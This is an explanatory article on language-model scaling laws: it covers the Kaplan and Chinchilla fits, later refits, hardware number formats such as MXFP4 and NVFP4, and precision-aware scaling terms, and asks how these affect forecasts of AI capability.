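# How reliable are AI capability forecasts when scaling laws include hardware terms?

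## Scaling laws, number formats and the steps from hardware to a forecast

A scaling law is a formula that predicts how well a neural network will perform from the resources used to train it. For language models, those resources are the size of the model, the amount of text and the number of arithmetic operations. Researchers fit the formula to the results of many small training runs, then use it to estimate how well a much larger model would perform. AI companies plan with these estimates because they can usually afford to train a very large model only once. Forecasters combine them with the growth of computing power to predict what AI systems will be able to do by a certain year.

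Early scaling laws counted operations regardless of how a chip carried them out. Multiplying two 16-bit numbers counted the same as multiplying two 4-bit numbers, which mattered little while developers trained their large models in 16 bits. Newer chips multiply 8-bit and 4-bit numbers several times faster than 16-bit numbers, with some loss of accuracy. Since late 2024, researchers have published scaling laws with terms for the number of bits and other details of the arithmetic. If these terms change a law's predictions, they also change the forecasts based on it.

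### Loss and the basic law

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Its loss on one token is the negative logarithm of the probability it assigned to the token that did come next, so a lower loss means a better prediction. Its loss on a text is the average over all the tokens. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) measured loss in nats, the unit used with the natural logarithm, in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. A loss of 2 nats corresponds to a typical probability of e^(−2), about 13.5 percent, for the correct token.

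N stands for the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, and D for the number of training tokens. For a dense model, which uses all its parameters on every token, the training computation C is roughly 6ND operations. When the model makes a prediction, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, which gives 2 operations. The backward pass, which works out how to adjust each parameter, takes about twice as many, which adds 4. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind, 2022) compared 6ND with a detailed count for six models between 73 million and 6.8 billion parameters. The detailed count was between 0.99 and 1.10 times 6ND.

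The same team trained over 400 models and fitted the law on which most later work builds:

L(N,D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the predicted loss. E is the loss that would remain at any scale, because even a perfect model cannot always predict which word a writer will choose. A/N^α is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and B/D^β is the extra loss from its limited training data. The coefficients A and B set the size of these two terms, and the exponents α and β set how fast they shrink as N and D grow. Theory for simpler settings suggests exponents around 0.5, but Hoffmann and colleagues fitted lower values, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

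Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, refitted the law to data they had reconstructed from a published chart and obtained E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, α = 0.3478, B = 2085.43 and β = 0.3658. Chinchilla, the model the DeepMind team used to test the law, has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. The refitted constants give it a loss of 1.8172 + 0.0815 + 0.0752, or about 1.974 nats. The floor, E, makes up 92 percent of that. Doubling the parameters would cut the size term by 21 percent but the total by less than 1 percent. A penalty of only 1 percent, or 0.02 nats, therefore equals about an eighth of the loss that more scale could still remove from Chinchilla.

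### Loss as a function of computation alone

Forecasters usually have an estimate of C and no separate estimates of N and D. To get from the law above to a curve in C, they assume that developers choose the compute-optimal split, the N and D that give the lowest loss for a fixed amount of computation. Since D = C/(6N), the law becomes

L = E + A/N^α + B·(6N/C)^β

With C fixed, a larger N shrinks the size term and enlarges the data term. The lowest point lies where the derivative with respect to N is zero, and there

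α·A/N^α = β·B/D^β

So at the best split the size term and the data term stand in the fixed ratio β to α. (For Chinchilla the ratio is 1.08, against a target of 1.05, so the model sits close to the optimum.) Solving for N and D gives

N = G·(C/6)^(β/(α+β)) and D = (1/G)·(C/6)^(α/(α+β)), where G = (αA/βB)^(1/(α+β))

Putting this N back into A/N^α shows that the size term falls as C^(−αβ/(α+β)). The data term is a fixed multiple of the size term, so it falls at the same rate, and the whole law collapses to

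L − E = K·C^(−γ), with γ = αβ/(α+β)

K combines the constants. The refitted exponents give γ = 0.178, and *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (Pearce and Song, 2024) reports the same value. With this exponent, ten times the computation removes about a third of the loss above the floor, and halving that loss takes about 49 times the computation.

Because α and β are nearly equal, the optimal N and D both grow roughly as the square root of C, and the ratio between them barely changes. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) derives this in detail. Besiroglu and colleagues put the best ratio at around 20 tokens per parameter. Developers often choose to train small models on more text than this, because small models are cheaper to run and the extra text still improves them. *Scaling Laws for Precision* (Kumar, Ankner and colleagues, 2024) gives the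 example of Meta's Llama-3-8B, trained on roughly 2,000 tokens per parameter. For a model like that, the compute-only curve predicts too low a loss, so a forecaster needs the law in N and D.

### How a chip stores a number

Computers store most non-integers as floating-point numbers, a binary version of scientific notation. Islam and Mikaitis (2026), in *Simulation of Custom-Precision OCP MX Block Floating-Point Formats and Arithmetic*, write such a number as

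x = (−1)^s · m · 2^e

The sign bit s makes a number positive or negative. The exponent e sets a power of two, which determines the number's rough size. The factor m, normally between 1 and 2, places the number between that power of two and the next, and the mantissa bits store the fractional part of m. More exponent bits widen a format's range, and more mantissa bits put its values closer together. BF16, a common 16-bit format for training, has 8 exponent bits and 7 mantissa bits. The 4-bit format E2M1 has 2 exponent bits and 1 mantissa bit.

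Ignoring the sign, E2M1 can represent only eight values: 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6. The steps between them are 0.5 up to 2, 1 from 2 to 4, and 2 from 4 to 6. Numbers in between are rounded to a neighbouring value, which is called quantization.

The numbers in a model do not all fall between 0.5 and 6, so the chip divides them by a scale factor before rounding and multiplies by it afterwards. A separate factor for every number would use up the storage that rounding saves. *Microscaling Data Formats for Deep Learning* (Rouhani, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual compromise, in which a block of neighbouring numbers shares one factor. A simple rule sets the factor to the largest magnitude in the block divided by 6, so that the largest number scales to a magnitude of 6, the maximum in E2M1. NVIDIA's engineers use this rule in *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025).

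In a block that holds 0.05, 0.11, 0.19 and 0.30, the largest value is 0.30, so the scale factor is 0.05. If the block also holds an outlier of 3.0, the scale factor rises to 0.5, and the other four numbers round to quite different values.

| Original | Divided by 0.05, then rounded | Recovered | Divided by 0.5, then rounded | Recovered with the outlier present |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1.0 → 1 | 0.05 | 0.10 → 0 | 0 |
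| 0.11 | 2.2 → 2 | 0.10 | 0.22 → 0 | 0 |
| 0.19 | 3.8 → 4 | 0.20 | 0.38 → 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.30 | 6.0 → 6 | 0.30 | 0.60 → 0.5 | 0.25 |

Without the outlier, two of the four numbers are recovered exactly and the other two are off by 0.01. With it, two of them round to zero and the other two round to the same value, so the mean squared error on the four rises about a hundredfold. The outlier is recovered exactly. *M2XFP* (2026) calls this dependence on one shared factor a critical bottleneck for 4-bit accuracy, since outliers are common in language models.

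Block size matters because an outlier harms only the numbers in its own block. If one value in a thousand is an outlier and outliers fall at random, about 3 percent of the ordinary values share a block with an outlier when blocks hold 32 numbers, and about 1.5 percent do when blocks hold 16. But smaller blocks need more storage. With 8-bit scale factors, *MXCode* (2026) gives a total of 4.25 bits per number for blocks of 32 and 4.50 for blocks of 16.

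The two main 4-bit formats use these block sizes. MXFP4, a standard from the industry body Open Compute Project, uses blocks of 32 and allows only powers of two as scale factors. NVIDIA's NVFP4 uses blocks of 16 and a finer 8-bit scale factor that has a mantissa. *UE5M3 FP4 Block Scaling for Stable Language Model Pretraining* (2026) explains that this finer factor has a narrower range, so NVFP4 adds one 32-bit factor for each whole array of numbers. MXFP4's restriction to powers of two reduces accuracy even without outliers. Under the conversion rule that Rouhani and colleagues give, the four numbers in the table get a scale factor of 0.0625 and become 0.0625, 0.125, 0.1875 and 0.25, so the largest shrinks by a sixth.

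The choice of scale factor can matter even when the format stays the same. *Four Over Six* (Cook, Guo and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a block containing 10, 20, 30 and 40. NVFP4's standard rule scales the 40 to 6, and the 30 comes back as 26. Scaling the 40 to 4 instead reproduces all four numbers exactly. Other blocks become less accurate that way, so the paper's method tries both for each block and keeps the better result. The term "4-bit" therefore only loosely describes what a chip does. Islam and Mikaitis add that the Open Compute Project's standard does not fix the internal precision or the order of additions when a chip sums products, and that makers of graphics chips do not document the exact behaviour.

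### Three uses of quantization

Developers quantize at different moments, and for a forecast of training it matters a good deal which one a result concerns.

Quantization after training rounds a finished model's numbers, often only the weights, which are the parameters that multiply a layer's inputs. The model then takes fewer resources to store and run, but the developer has already trained it at full precision. Quantization of weights during training rounds them at every step so that the model adapts to the rounding. Kumar and colleagues point out that this doesn't save training computation either, because the chip still multiplies in high precision. Of the three practices, only fully low-precision training saves training computation. It also rounds the activations, which are the intermediate results that pass from layer to layer, and the gradients, which carry the corrections in the backward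 pass. Chips that multiply in NVFP4 need both inputs in that format, and Cook and colleagues conclude that efficient training requires weights, activations and gradients all in 4 bits.

The accuracy a model loses in a given number format depends heavily on the conversion method. Rouhani and colleagues converted ResNet-50, an image classifier from the 2010s, to MXFP4. At full precision it labels 77.4 percent of test images correctly. Accuracy fell to 42.4 percent with plain rounding after training, to 70.0 percent with a rounding procedure that uses a small set of sample data to limit the error, and to 74.9 percent with a short period of further training with rounding switched on. The precision penalty, which is the extra loss of a low-precision model over the same model in higher precision, therefore depends on more than the bit count. These results are a weak guide to the size of the effect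 in a modern language model.

Low-precision training can also use higher precision for parts of the model. *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* describes a 12-billion-parameter model trained with 16 percent of its linear layers, where most of the multiplication happens, in 16-bit precision. The attention calculations also used higher precision, and the master copy of the weights was kept in 32 bits. When every linear layer used 4 bits, training diverged. A training recipe in this sense covers the rounding method, any transformation of the numbers before rounding and the choice of layers that keep more bits. A scaling-law term fitted under one recipe may not hold under another.

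### From money to a date

A forecast of AI capability that starts from hardware runs through five links.

1. Money and chips. A developer buys or rents a number of chips for a period. Hoffmann and colleagues observe that developers often know this budget in advance.
2. Operations performed. This is the number of chips, times the seconds they run, times the operations per second that they manage in practice.
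3. Loss. The scaling law turns operations, or N and D, into a predicted loss.
4. Task scores. A second fitted relation turns loss into scores on tests of, say, programming or mathematics.
5. Dated capability. The forecaster assumes a growth rate for money and chips and works out the year in which the score passes some threshold.

The number format affects two links in this chain, in opposite directions. Using fewer bits allows more operations for the same money at the second link, but raises the loss for the same number of operations at the third, where a hardware-dependent term enters the law. Kumar and colleagues combine the two effects by assuming that the compute used per operation is proportional to the number of bits P, so that C = (6/16)·NDP in units of 16-bit work, though they note that real savings are usually smaller. NVIDIA's published speeds for its own chips only partly fit this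 rule. *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* lists 8-bit multiplication at 2 times the speed of BF16, as the rule predicts, but 6-bit also at 2 times, where the rule predicts 2.7. For 4-bit multiplication it lists 4 times on the GB200 chip and 6 times on the GB300, so the speed gained from using fewer bits can differ even between two chips from the same maker.

A number format's effect on loss does not translate evenly into accuracy across tasks. When Rouhani and colleagues rounded the trained GPT-3 model to MXFP4, its accuracy on a set of easy science questions barely changed (74.4 percent before, 74.8 after), but its accuracy at guessing the last word of a long passage fell from 75.5 to 62.3 percent.

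For the forecast as a whole, the question is whether a hardware-dependent term shifts it by a known factor, changes its slope or breaks it. The algebra above separates these cases. Suppose that low precision makes a model behave like a full-precision model with fewer parameters, fN instead of N, where f is a fixed fraction. This is the idea of the effective parameter count, on which Kumar and colleagues build their training law. Replacing N by fN and minimizing again gives

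L − E = K·(fC)^(−γ)

The floor and the exponent stay the same, and the low-precision run matches a full-precision run with f times as many operations. If 4-bit operations run four times as fast, f is 0.7, and multiplication takes up nearly all the running time, the developer gains a factor of 2.8 in effective computation. In a forecast where training computation grows fourfold a year, this one-time gain brings every date forward by about nine months.

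A change in slope is a more serious problem because its effect grows with scale. If low precision lowered γ from 0.178 to 0.168 and the two curves agreed at today's scale, a low-precision run would need 51 percent more operations to match the loss that a high-precision run reaches with a thousand times today's computation. At a million times, it would need 128 percent more. Such a small difference in exponent could easily be mistaken for noise over the range of scales that small experiments cover.

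The forecast fails if low precision adds a penalty that no amount of computation can remove, or one that grows with training. Kumar and colleagues report a growing penalty for quantization after training. The more tokens a model of a given size is trained on, the more rounding degrades it, until additional data makes the rounded model worse, which a curve that falls steadily with C cannot represent.

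Distinguishing a shift in a scaling curve from a change in its slope requires measurements at several scales, which take a lot of compute. NVIDIA's engineers trained a model with 8 billion parameters in both 4-bit formats. MXFP4 needed 1.36 trillion tokens to reach the loss that NVFP4 reached with 1 trillion, and therefore 1.36 times as many operations. The comparison covers only one model size, so the factor may differ for a model a hundred times larger. *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* leaves scaling laws for the two formats to future work.

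## What refitting the published data has changed since 2020

A hardware-dependent term is part of a larger scaling law whose constants have changed several times. Since 2020, research groups have fitted laws to similar training runs, sometimes to the same data points, and reached different exponents, floors and advice on how to allocate a compute budget. Later work traced many of these differences to specific choices in counting, training or curve fitting.

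### Two laws applied to one budget

Kaplan and colleagues, at OpenAI, trained models with 768 to 1.5 billion parameters on 22 million to 23 billion tokens. They fitted the law

L(N,D) = [(N_c/N)^(α_N/α_D) + D_c/D]^(α_D)

with α_N = 0.076 and α_D = 0.095, where N_c and D_c are also fitted constants. The law has no floor, although the team noted that the loss must level off eventually. To find the best split of a budget they used a related formula, with training steps in place of tokens, and obtained N ∝ C^0.73 and D ∝ C^0.27. A developer with ten times the computation would then train a model 5.4 times larger on only 1.9 times as much text. "Big models may be more important than big data," they wrote.

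Hoffmann and colleagues trained models of up to 16 billion parameters, each size on several amounts of text. They estimated the best split between model size and data in three ways. Tracing the lowest loss that any run reached at each amount of computation gave an exponent for N of 0.50. Fixing the computation at nine levels and finding the best model size at each gave 0.49. Fitting the additive law from the previous section, with its separate terms for size and data, to all the runs gave 0.46. All three estimates imply that model size and data should grow at about the same rate.

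The two papers' fits divide a large compute budget very differently. DeepMind spent 5.76 × 10^23 operations training Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens. The table shows how each fit would divide that budget.

| Fit | Parameters | Tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues | 485 billion | 198 billion | 0.4 |
| Hoffmann and colleagues, lowest loss at each amount of computation | 67 billion | 1.5 trillion | 22 |
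| Hoffmann and colleagues, additive law | 40 billion | 2.4 trillion | 59 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues, additive law refitted | 72 billion | 1.3 trillion | 18 |

(Kaplan's formula assumes very small batches. At the batch size the team recommends, a run takes twice the computation, so the calculation for the top row uses half the budget.)

The refitted law predicts a loss of 2.013 nats for the model with 485 billion parameters and 1.974 for the best split. A developer who used the best split could reach 2.013 nats with about 30 percent of the computation. The model with 40 billion parameters would end up only 0.003 nats above the best split, which is equivalent to wasting about 11 percent of the computation. Near the optimum, missing the best model size by almost a factor of two barely raises the loss.

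Hoffmann and colleagues tested their advice by training Chinchilla on the same computing budget as Gopher, with a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the text. Chinchilla scored 67.6 percent on MMLU, a set of exam-like questions on 57 subjects, against 60.0 percent for Gopher. The two models also used different optimizers, the algorithms that adjust the parameters, so the comparison does not fully isolate the effect of model size and data. In a smaller test that held more constant, the team trained two models with 10^21 operations each, one close to the 4.68 billion parameters that Kaplan's law gives as optimal and one close to the 2.86 billion that Hoffmann's gives. The smaller model finished with the lower loss.

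### Why the two laws disagreed

Hoffmann and colleagues suspected the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters. Developers usually raise it during a warm-up and then lower it gradually. Kaplan's team used one long schedule for every run, so a measurement taken partway through came from a model whose learning rate was still high. The loss was therefore higher than it would have been in a run planned for that length. Two groups checked this explanation in 2024, and both found that other causes mattered more.

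Pearce and Song put much of the gap down to the way Kaplan's team counted parameters. A language model contains an embedding table, which holds a list of numbers for every token in its vocabulary. Kaplan's team left this table out of N because models of different depths then fell on a single curve. Pearce and Song fitted a formula for the total to the sizes of DeepMind's models:

N_total = N + 47,491·N^(1/3)

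Here N excludes the embedding table, which is almost five times as large as the rest of the model when N is 1 million, about the same size at 10 million, and only 0.2 percent as large at 100 billion. Leaving out the table therefore makes model size seem to grow faster than it does. To measure the effect, Pearce and Song used the additive law to generate artificial training curves for 20 models in Kaplan's size range, then fitted the exponent without counting the embeddings. They got 0.74 with the original constants and 0.78 with the refitted ones, both close to Kaplan's 0.73. They also trained five real models with fewer than 5 million parameters and got an exponent of 0.49 with all parameters counted and 0.74 without the embeddings.

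Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) analysed over 900 training runs in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, using models of 5 million to 901 million parameters. They reproduced Kaplan's set-up on two collections of web text, then corrected it one step at a time.

| Set-up, each row adding to the one above | Exponent of N, RefinedWeb text | Exponent of N, OpenWebText2 text |
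|---|---|---|
| Kaplan's set-up | 0.835 | 0.864 |
| Operations of the last layer counted | 0.706 | 0.699 |
| Warm-up shortened for small models | 0.602 | 0.603 |
| Learning-rate decay matched to each run | 0.571 | 0.574 |
| Optimizer settings tuned for each size, constant learning rate | 0.497 | 0.518 |

The top row is close to 0.88, the exponent that Kaplan's team measured directly. They got 0.73 by calculating what the same models would have achieved with smaller batches.

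The last layer turns the model's internal state into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Leaving it out understates the computation by about 10 percent for the larger models and about 90 percent for the smallest. Kaplan's warm-up lasted 1.57 billion tokens, which is more than the smallest models should see in their whole training, so those models had to train past their best stopping point to finish it. Batches of half a million tokens were also too large for them, because their short runs then had only a few hundred steps.

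The remedy that Hoffmann and colleagues had in mind, matching the learning rate decay to each run, moved the exponent by only 0.03. Extrapolated to Chinchilla's budget, the fit in the fourth row of the table gives an optimal model size of 183 billion parameters, and the fully tuned fit gives 77 billion.

Porian's runs are the stronger evidence on how much each cause contributed, because the team changed the factors one at a time in real training. Counting accounts for between 0.13 and 0.17 of a total fall of about 0.34, and warm-up and optimizer settings account for most of the rest. All of these faults distorted the results for small models more than for large ones, which biased the fitted exponent. For example, correcting the warm-up and the batch size lowered the loss considerably at small scale but barely changed it at large scale. The same bias could arise in low-precision experiments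 if a training recipe suits some model sizes better than others.

The papers also disagreed about how fast loss falls with computation. Kaplan's team measured L ∝ C^(−0.057), whereas the refitted additive law gives L − E ∝ C^(−0.178). Much of this difference comes from the floor. If L = E + K·C^(−γ), then the slope of the curve on logarithmic axes is

d ln L / d ln C = −γ·(L − E)/L

With the refitted constants, the slope is −0.058 at a loss of 2.7 nats, where small models operate, but only −0.014 at Chinchilla's loss. A straight line fitted to small models therefore predicts too much progress for large ones. Kaplan's exponent implies a 12 percent lower loss for every tenfold increase in computation, while the refitted law implies a 2.7 percent reduction for a tenfold increase from Chinchilla's level. Pearce and Song recovered roughly Kaplan's exponent from the additive law by leaving out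 the floor and the embeddings and fitting only small models. Kaplan and colleagues had calculated that their own equations would become inconsistent at around 10^24 operations, give or take a factor of ten.

### One data set, several sets of constants

Besiroglu and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI refitted the scaling law to 240 of DeepMind's data points. They read each model's size and computation from the position of its dot in the published chart, and its loss from the dot's colour. The colour scale limits the accuracy of the loss to about 0.01 nats.

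| Constant | Original fit | Refit | Standard error of refit |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | 1.6934 | 1.8172 | 0.03 |
| A | 406.4 | 482.01 | 124.58 |
| α | 0.3392 | 0.3478 | 0.02 |
| B | 410.7 | 2085.43 | 1293.23 |
| β | 0.2849 | 0.3658 | 0.02 |

The replication team found two faults in DeepMind's original fit. The paper rounded β, the exponent in the data term, to 0.28, which inflates that term by about 13 percent for a typical run on 10^11 tokens. More seriously, DeepMind's team averaged the errors over the training runs instead of adding them up, which caused the fitting program to stop before it reached the best constants. One of the DeepMind team's lead members confirmed this after the replication appeared.

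The early stop also explains some implausibly narrow error bars. Hoffmann and colleagues reported that the exponent for N in the additive fit lay between 0.454 and 0.455. They got this range by bootstrapping, which means refitting the law many times to random samples of the data to see how much the answer varies. It hardly varied because the program kept stopping early. Besiroglu and colleagues obtained 0.513, with an 80 percent interval about 0.05 wide, and calculated that an interval as narrow as the original would take some 600,000 training runs. *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) extracted the data from the same chart with a different method and found an interval of 0.045 around an exponent of about 0.50. The narrow range reappeared when each refit started from the finished solution, a common shortcut.

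An interval of 0.05 in the exponent is tolerable for choosing model size, because over a thousandfold increase in computation its two ends differ by a factor of 1.4 in the recommended number of parameters. The refit also removed an inconsistency in the original paper, whose additive law implied far more text per parameter than its other two methods did, and far more than Chinchilla was trained on.

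The change in the floor matters more for a forecast. Further scale could still remove 0.23 nats from Chinchilla's loss under the original constants, but 0.16 under the refitted ones. The precision penalty of 0.02 nats therefore rises from 9 percent of the remaining improvement to about 12.5 percent.

### Terms for inference cost and for experts

The best split for training ignores the cost of running the model afterwards. Sardana and Frankle took up this question in 2023 by minimizing the cost of training and use together:

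total operations = 6ND + 2N·T

where T is the number of tokens the model will process in use. The refitted law shows the size of the effect. A model half as large as Chinchilla would reach the same loss with 3.6 trillion training tokens. Its training would take 30 percent more computation, but each token in use would cost half as much, and the extra training would pay for itself after about 2.5 trillion tokens. Such a model has about 100 training tokens per parameter, even though the underlying law and its constants are the same as before.

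A mixture-of-experts model needs a change to the law itself. It contains many parallel sub-networks, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them. The total number of parameters can then grow much faster than the computation per token. Clark and colleagues proposed a law for these models in 2022. With M for the number of experts and N for the size of the corresponding dense model, it reads

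log L = a·log N + b·log M + c·log N·log M + d

In the scaling law that Clark's team fitted, the benefit of extra experts depends on b + c·log N, where N is model size. The benefit shrank as the model grew, which would make extra experts nearly useless above some size. Hoffmann and colleagues pointed out that Clark's team had trained every model on the same number of tokens, as Kaplan's had, and may therefore have underestimated the benefit. Precision-aware laws also add terms to an existing formula, so similar experimental design choices can distort them.

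Readers of a published law often cannot check for such distortions. Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer (2025), in *(Mis)Fitting*, surveyed 51 papers on scaling. Of these, 45 stated a quantified law, but only 28 described how they fitted the curve and 19 provided analysis code. Fifteen did not report how they counted parameters or operations, a choice that explains part of Kaplan's result. Most of the papers that reported the number of data points used fewer than 50 per law, and only 13 of the 51 trained a model with more than 2 billion parameters.

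### Two new forms from 2026

Until recently, most of the corrections left the additive form alone. That form assumes that extra data helps a small model exactly as much as a large one. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, tested the assumption at Meta. In mathematical terms, the additive law requires the mixed derivative ∂²L/∂N∂D to be zero. The team estimated this derivative from a public set of 404 training runs known as Farseer and found it mostly negative, so increasing both N and D lowers the loss by more than the two separate gains combined. Their law adds a single exponent, k:

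L(N,D) = (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k + E

This formula is the additive law when k = 1, and it has the form of Kaplan's 2020 law when E = 0, β = 1 and k = 0.095.

For the main test, the team sorted the Farseer runs into 14 groups by their ratio of tokens to parameters, set aside the eight runs with the most computation in each group, and fitted the laws to the rest. On the 112 runs set aside, the average error was 0.60 percent for the coupled law and 2.34 percent, or 3.9 times as much, for the additive law. The additive law's error was largest near the ratios developers would choose for efficient training. Its average error is larger than many of the precision penalties that a hardware-dependent term has to capture. Experimenters can avoid most of this problem by comparing two runs with the same N and D that differ only in precision, because the error of the basic law then largely cancels.

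The coupled law's advantage over the additive law varies with the data. On seven Farseer runs well beyond the range of the fit, its error was 2.31 percent, barely below the additive law's 2.46 percent. On three large runs from Meta's own experiments, its error was 0.70 percent, against 5.17 percent for the additive law. On the reconstructed Chinchilla data, the two laws were about equally accurate. Videau and colleagues suggest that differences in tuning may partly explain why some data sets show stronger coupling than others. For extrapolating only along one fixed ratio of tokens to parameters, a simple power law with a floor did nearly as well as the coupled law, with an average error of 0.99 percent.

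The formula for the best split is the same in the coupled form, because the N that minimizes the expression in brackets also minimizes its k-th power. But the fitted constants change, so the best split does too. On the Farseer data, the additive law gives about 380 tokens per parameter at 2 × 10^25 operations, a budget roughly 5,000 times that of the largest run in the main data set. The coupled law gives between 20 and 40, which agrees with a direct estimate from the slopes of the data. The best ratio falls as computation grows in this fit but rises in the fit to Meta's own runs.

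Caballero, Jaini and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Neural Scaling Laws*, published a much more flexible form in May 2026. It accepts many inputs at once, including batch size and learning rate, and it allows breaks, where a curve passes smoothly from one slope to another. With one input x and one break, the central part of the formula reduces to

y = a + b·x^(−c₀)·(1 + (x^(c₁)/d)^(1/f))^(−f)

The quantity y − a falls as x^(−c₀) well before the break and as x^(−(c₀+c₁)) well after it. The constant d sets where the break occurs, and f sets how sharp it is.

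The form extrapolated better than its rivals on 8 of 9 language tasks and 14 of 23 image tasks. Caballero and colleagues also obtained the original Chinchilla measurements from the DeepMind team. On the runs they held out from this data, the form's typical error was 0.4 percent, compared with 1.7 percent for the additive law. A simplified version of their formula came almost as close, so much of the gain does not require the full formula. The paper also finds that even a more flexible formula needs data points close to a break to predict what happens beyond it. Small runs that end well before the break contain too little information about the new slope.

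### What survived and what moved

All of these laws describe a smooth decline in loss as developers add parameters and fresh text, provided they tune the runs well. The finding of diminishing returns has also survived refitting. Even in Kaplan's law, which has no floor, each tenfold increase in computation removes fewer nats than the one before. The advice to increase data along with model size has held up since 2022, at least as a rough guide. Hoffmann and colleagues repeated their fixed-budget experiment on collections of web pages and computer code, and found exponents for N of 0.50 and 0.53, respectively.

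The best ratio of tokens to parameters is less settled. Trends in the Skaling data conflict, and Besiroglu and colleagues cite work by the Chinese company DeepSeek in which better training text lowered the ratio. Hoffmann and colleagues saw the relation between computation and the best model size bend at larger budgets, so the estimated ratio also depends on which runs are included in the fit.

Estimates of the loss floor have changed even when the data stayed the same. For the Chinchilla runs, the original fit put the floor at 1.69 nats and the refit put it at 1.82. Videau and colleagues obtained 1.91 with the additive law and 1.85 with the coupled one. With the original constants, the predicted loss reaches 1.82 nats, the refit's floor, at about 47 times Gopher's budget. On the Farseer data, switching to the coupled law lowered the fitted floor from 0.45 to 0.03. Videau and colleagues do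 not conclude that the loss could fall almost to zero. None of their runs is large enough for the loss to level off, and without such runs a slow decline towards a low floor is hard to distinguish from a faster decline towards a high one.

The exponent for computation changes along with the floor, from 0.155 with the original Chinchilla constants to 0.178 with the refitted ones. In the coupled law the exponent becomes kγ, which is about 0.10 on Meta's own runs, compared with 0.16 for the additive law. These changes are larger than the drop of 0.01 in the previous section's example of a changed slope. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, found that for four published data sets, laws that fit equally well can give estimates that differ by a factor of 14 to 146 for the computation needed to reach a given loss far beyond the data.

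The effective parameter count holds up better. With fN in place of N, the coupled law becomes L − E = [K·(fC)^(−γ)]^k at the best split of compute between parameters and data, so f still multiplies compute. Its estimated value is also fairly stable. A precision penalty of 0.02 nats on Chinchilla corresponds to f = 0.54 with the original constants and 0.53 with the refitted ones, because f depends on how quickly loss changes with model size and not on the loss floor E.

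## Small controlled experiments that added precision and block size to the law

Only experiments can show whether the effective fraction f of a model's parameters stays the same as models and training runs grow. Between November 2024 and May 2025, three teams each trained hundreds of small models in different number formats and fitted a new scaling-law term to the results. All three found that fewer bits raise the loss. But when their formulas are extended to a 4-bit model with a trillion parameters, they give effective sizes of 19, 5 and 42 percent of the real one.

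### Bits as missing parameters

Kumar and colleagues trained 465 models with 30 to 220 million parameters on 1.5 to 26 billion tokens. They rounded three parts of the model to integer formats with 3 to 12 bits, alone and in combination: the weights, the activations, and the key-value cache, which holds intermediate results that the attention calculation uses again. A smaller model with more bits per weight could match the loss of a larger model with fewer. The team therefore kept the additive law and replaced N in it with

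N_eff = N·(1 − e^(−P_w/γ_w))·(1 − e^(−P_a/γ_a))·(1 − e^(−P_kv/γ_kv))

The three P's are the numbers of bits in the weights, activations and cache, and each γ measures how sensitive that part is to rounding. The first few bits add a lot of effective size, and later ones add little. Multiplying the factors assumes that the three kinds of rounding affect the model independently. To test this, the team fitted each γ on runs with only one part rounded. These constants predicted the results of runs with more than one part rounded about as well as constants fitted on all the runs.

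This form, which shrinks N, explained 82 percent of the variation in loss on held-out runs. Shrinking D instead explained 74 percent, and shrinking both explained 84 percent but required one more constant. The team kept the simpler N-only form, partly because it is easier to interpret.

The fitted constants are E = 2.765, A = 4,299, B = 18,060, γ_w = 2.67, γ_a = 2.21 and γ_kv = 0.96, with α and β tied together at 0.4965. In an appendix, every exponent also contains an offset n, so each factor is 1 − e^(n − P/γ), with n = 0.30, 1.41 and 2.42 respectively. With all three parts at the same precision, their product f is 0.83 at 8 bits, 0.74 at 7 and 0.19 at 4. If compute is proportional to the number of bits, the best precision maximizes f/P. This ratio peaks at 7.0 bits, in line with the 7 to 8 bits that Kumar and colleagues report. Without the offsets, it peaks at about 3.5 bits.

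Under this fit, a developer who has to train in 4 bits should build a model about 4.6 times as large as the 16-bit optimum for the same budget and train it on about 12 percent less text.

The team tested the optimum on models with up to 1.7 billion parameters, using floating-point formats from 4 to 32 bits at equal compute. The lowest losses did fall near 7 to 8 bits. But at 4 bits, the floating-point results began to depart from the predictions, which were based on integer runs. Formats of that size matter most for new chips. The experiments also differ from real low-precision training in other ways. The chips only simulated the rounding and multiplied in higher precision. The team rounded the forward pass, which computes the model's predictions, but not the backward pass. Each whole array of activations shared a single scale factor, so one outlier could make the rounding less accurate for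 the entire array. The team measured only loss, not task scores.

### When the rounding comes after training

The same paper has a separate term for models that a developer trains in 16 bits and rounds at the end. Kumar and colleagues rounded the weights of their finished models with a standard method called GPTQ, and later with two others that gave the same pattern. They fitted the extra loss as

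δ = C_T·(D^0.507/N^0.344)·e^(−P/0.591)

Removing one bit multiplies this penalty by 5.4. Training on ten times as much text multiplies it by 3.2, and using ten times as many parameters divides it by 2.2. If tokens grow in proportion to parameters, the penalty still grows, roughly as the parameter count to the power 0.16. The team's intuition is that a model trained on more text packs more information into its weights, so the same rounding destroys more of it. The team labels a longer theoretical discussion in the paper "speculative".

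Setting the derivative of the total loss with respect to D to zero gives the critical data size, beyond which more text makes the rounded model worse:

D_crit = [β·B·N^γ_N·e^(P/γ_post) / (γ_D·C_T)]^(1/(γ_D + β))

Here γ_N = 0.344, γ_D = 0.507 and γ_post = 0.591 are the constants from the penalty formula. Each additional bit multiplies the amount of text needed to reach the point by 5.4, so at 8 bits no realistic amount reaches it. Kumar and colleagues find that for models with far more than a thousand tokens per parameter, the damage becomes noticeable at around 5 bits and dominates below that.

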